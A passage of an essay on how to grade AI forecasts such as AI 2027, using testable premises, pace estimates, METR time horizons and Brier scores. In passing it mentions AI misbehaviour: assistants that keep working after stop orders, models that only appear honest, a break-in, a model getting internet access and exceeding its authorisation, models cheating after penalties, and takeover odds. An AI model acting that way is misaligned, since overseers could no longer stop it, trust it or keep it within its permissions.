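Lifland's adjustment covers mistakes that nobody has found yet. Forecasters find some of them only when they compare their assumptions with what happened, and the comparison is more convincing if they said beforehand what would count as a mistake.

### Writing the test first

A testable premise specifies something people can observe, a date, and a result that would count against it. "Firms will trust their assistants" has none of these. The table gives one test for each kind of premise.

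| Premise | Observable | Date | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture: leading companies' best models reason in vectors that people cannot read | Reports by independent evaluators with access to the internal models of three leading companies | 30 April 2027 | All three models still reason in readable text |
| Motivation: the assistant stops whenever a manager tells it to | Its response to 1,000 "stop" messages, some blunt and some hesitant, at random points in its work | 31 March 2027 | It carries on after more than 10 of them |
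| Capability: the best system has an 80% time horizon of three working weeks | METR's estimate | 31 December 2026 | The whole confidence interval lies below 120 hours |
| Response: half the firms that buy the assistant let it cancel contracts without asking | Permission settings at 500 randomly chosen buyers | 31 December 2027 | Fewer than 45% allow it |

The capability premise comes from a real forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that a typical run of the scenario's timelines model reaches that horizon by the end of 2026. The April 2027 date comes from the scenario's prediction about neuralese, and the other details are invented.

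Testing an assumption doesn't always settle whether it is true. Outsiders can't check the architecture premise unless companies let them examine unreleased models. METR's time-horizon estimates become very imprecise once the horizons exceed the length of its test tasks, and an interval from 50 to 2,000 hours would neither refute the capability premise nor support it much.

Vague forecasts are harder to grade. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, marks as false a prediction that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI "o-series" model solving a Millennium Prize mathematics problem in 2025. One such miss doesn't show poor forecasting, since four in ten forecasts at 60% should fail. The collection grades Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human as "mostly false", but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to judge. *My AI Predictions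 for 2027*, a sceptic's post, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027, which is also hard to grade because people could disagree about what counts as "meaningfully".

Other people can sometimes make a vague forecast testable. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to define this prediction precisely enough to prove it true or false, and describes what would have to happen along the way. These intermediate predictions are useful because people can find out that they are wrong while there is still time to change a plan.

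### How *AI 2027* has fared

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a detailed scenario and later checked it against real events. If the world is roughly following the scenario, they estimate how fast it is moving by comparison and shift the remaining dates accordingly. A pace of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast.

In February 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025 and put the overall pace at about 65%. The results varied a lot.

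| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% coding time horizon | A typical run of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| The same horizon | The graph first published, which contained an error | 0.66 times the predicted pace |

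The last two rows use the same measurements. Coding progress was on schedule or a third too slow, depending on which curve represents the scenario.

The 65% also depends on how the graders combined their results, which was to average over categories such as computing power and revenue. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The graders prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative about timelines. That is a sensible reason, but if a weighting rule had been published with the scenario, they would not have had to choose one afterwards.

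The score for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research, was especially low. One of the authors, replying to an assessment by Second Thoughts, explained that this was mostly because they had changed their minds about the level of uplift, not its growth. If they had expected uplift to rise from 1.3 to 1.5 in a year, and it actually rose from 1.1 to 1.3, it would have grown by the predicted amount but would show no growth when measured from their original starting point.

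The authors graded the rest of the story in words. They judged that, as predicted, AI assistants for ordering food or managing a budget had struggled to find users, and coding agents had begun to work more like employees. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but found a lead of two months at most. They had also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. They called the "MechaHitler" episode only a possible counterexample, because users' prompts partly caused it. Some accurate details deserve little credit, such as the description of a company training its model on a written specification, which the authors acknowledge was already true when the scenario came out.

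In August 2026 the group raised its estimate of the pace from 65% to between 70% and 90%. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calculates that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75%, and Kokotajlo adds that 60% would mean early 2028. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up, because the group had also dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had lagged far behind.

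The authors found their section on early 2026, about coding automation, very accurate. The next section was less accurate, since the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public cares about AI. They wonder whether they chose the wrong survey to measure this, and they may be right, but graders should also question their measures when a forecast appears correct.

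### Five months ahead, or falling behind

In a report published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (roughly 2^0.8), five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a probability below 4% to such a large speed-up by November. All of them now expect that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI will make human researchers unnecessary in 2027.

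The evidence behind "five months ahead" is thin. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, METR's range implies a speed-up from AI of anywhere between 1.2 and 2.4. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, and that METR's access depends on the company's cooperation. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%, but not by much. He also suspects that many people are making revisions they should have made months ago.

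In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examines real work inside AI companies and reaches a very different conclusion. He reports that the length of tasks OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* implies. Both findings could be correct. METR measured Anthropic's progress on well-specified tests, while Naam used OpenAI and Google data on messier tasks because Anthropic has not released comparable detail.

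Naam thinks the gap between forecasts and real work is growing every month. Redwood Research had estimated that AI's time horizons were only two or three times shorter on AI companies' internal tasks than on METR's tasks, and saw no sign that the difference was growing rapidly. More data from the companies could settle that disagreement, regardless of when human-level AI arrives.

Outside assessments like Naam's are useful because the 65% and the 70% to 90% both come from people grading their own predictions. They publish their calculations and admit misses, but they still choose what to count. An earlier outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. The scenario was then about six months old, so events had taken six months to cover five months of the story, a pace of about 83%. The authors' own figure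 was lower, so in this case they graded themselves more harshly than the outsider did.

### Older forecasts, and some that were too slow

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster owes much to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story he published in 2021, before ChatGPT. It anticipated chatbots, models that reason step by step in text, and the use of more computing power to answer a question. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got everything right, but lists exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The rise in AI propaganda he expected did not happen. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, co-wrote *AI 2027*, so this isn't an independent assessment either.

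Two of those errors were forecasts that were too slow. The third was mainly an error about people, since a model that can write propaganda has little effect unless somebody uses it and an audience believes what it writes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also underestimated progress on a coding benchmark. Its median forecast was 14%, and a model has since scored 33%, though the forecast and the score may refer to different sets of problems. In a separate survey about 2025, cited by the *AI 2027* team, forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenues by about half. Because these two errors were in opposite directions, it would be misleading to call the forecasters simply "too fast" or "too slow".

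Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast shows the value of grading each input separately. She used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power advanced AI would need. According to a retrospective by "Scott", quoted in a reader's comment under the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she came close on spending and the price of computing power, but algorithms improved by 200% a year instead of the 30% she had assumed. Over five years, 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200% a year multiplies it by 243. Cotra had said she was least sure of her assumption about algorithms. Someone who graded only her final date could have concluded that her whole method was wrong, even though one input caused most of the error.

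### What a good grade is evidence for

Most of these grades concern capability or money, which people can measure, and they provide much less evidence about motivation. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that a system can complete three-week projects. If a capable system would pass a test 80% of the time and an incapable one 10%, a pass raises the probability to 89%. Now suppose she gives even odds that the system is honest rather than just good at appearing honest. If an honest system would pass an honesty test 95% of the time and one that only appears honest would pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability only to 51%.

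*AI 2027* could therefore be right about revenue and coding but wrong about what its AI systems pursue. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland himself puts the probability of AI systems having the goals in the story at perhaps 10% to 20%. Experiments can separate some motives, so another reader of the forum copy is too pessimistic in arguing that nobody can judge a claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong. But even a serious failure like the July break-in is consistent with several motives.

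A forecast can also be right for the wrong reasons. If AI does take over AI research in 2027, the original *AI 2027* model will look more accurate than the group's later ones, although it contained a bug and a mistaken premise that made its dates too early. Anyone who judged the models only by the outcome would return to the one with known errors. The later models might still describe the process better and have the wrong date because of one badly chosen input.

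Forecasters can also agree on the measurements but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that a person may expect human-level AI to arrive late because she thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it, not because she expects low scores, so rising scores would not refute her view. Accuracy on a one-year benchmark question also doesn't guarantee accuracy about AGI. As Sarma and colleagues note, no forecast of AGI's arrival has yet come true, so we can't tell from past results which forecasters are good at predicting it.

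### Forecasts that change what happens

Some forecasts come true partly because people believe them. Moore's Law began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving. The industry then built its investment plans around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", according to Sarma and colleagues. So its long success is evidence about how companies coordinated as well as about the technology. Forecasts of early AGI could attract money and staff to AI in the same way.

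A forecast might affect the AI systems it describes, since models learn from text that includes stories about dangerous AI. AI Futures Project rejected this concern in the title of a July 2025 post, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. Researchers can test the concern, at least in small models, by adding such stories to the training data of one model and not another.

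Warnings can also make the outcomes they predict less likely. Lifland and colleagues predict a rapid takeoff in 2027 and call for a pause in the same post. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and argues for slowing down now. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, so he has some influence over whether that condition holds. If developers take his advice and no takeover follows, that won't show his forecast was wrong, because its condition wasn't met.

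If people act on a warning and the disaster does not happen, the forecast is neither refuted nor confirmed, so graders need to look at earlier steps. When a town evacuates after a flood warning, the height of the river is much better evidence of the forecaster's accuracy than the absence of deaths. In Christiano's case, graders could check before any takeover whether AI sped up research as he expected and whether models kept finding cleverer ways to cheat after developers penalised cheating.

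### Scoring forecasts after the pauses of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them briefly got internet access through a misconfiguration. It also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation.

Both pauses have ended. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October. The report dates the misconfiguration incident to 2 September, but other coverage gives 20 September, so the training pause lasted at most about four weeks and perhaps only 11 days. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1. It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior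 Release* (2026).

AI Futures Project's August forecasts assumed that progress would go as fast as is technically feasible. Read strictly, that assumption failed within weeks, and OpenAI's frontier training still runs without internet access, which may slow it further. Estimating the delay and allowing for it is better than discarding a forecast for 2028 because one company paused for a few weeks.

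Suppose a forecaster gave a 90% chance that an Automated Coder would exist by the end of June 2028 if nobody slowed AI down. Pauses then delayed development by two months in total. If the system arrives in May, her prediction came true on time despite the pauses. If it arrives in August, she should still get credit, because without the pauses it would have arrived in June. If it has not arrived by December, two months of delay cannot explain the miss. A two-year ban on large training runs would leave the forecast untested. Estimating the delay takes judgement, since it need not equal the length of the pause if competitors keep working or the paused company's staff prepare other experiments.

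Forecasters need to set the rule for discarding forecasts in advance. A common measure of accuracy, the *Brier score*, is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% about events that happen half the time gets 0.01 for each hit and 0.81 for each miss, an average of 0.41. Saying 50% every time would have earned 0.25. But if she blames every miss on some pause and discards it, her average falls to an excellent 0.01. The rule should therefore depend only on how much developers slowed down, for example by more than six months, and never on whether the forecast came true. "No substantial deliberate slowdown", the condition in the November update, still needs a number of that kind.

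Forecasts from before August 2026 are harder to score because they had no settled condition of this kind, and the group has since added one to its supplementary materials. A fair grader would use the wording from when each forecast appeared and, where that wording was ambiguous, report the score under both readings.
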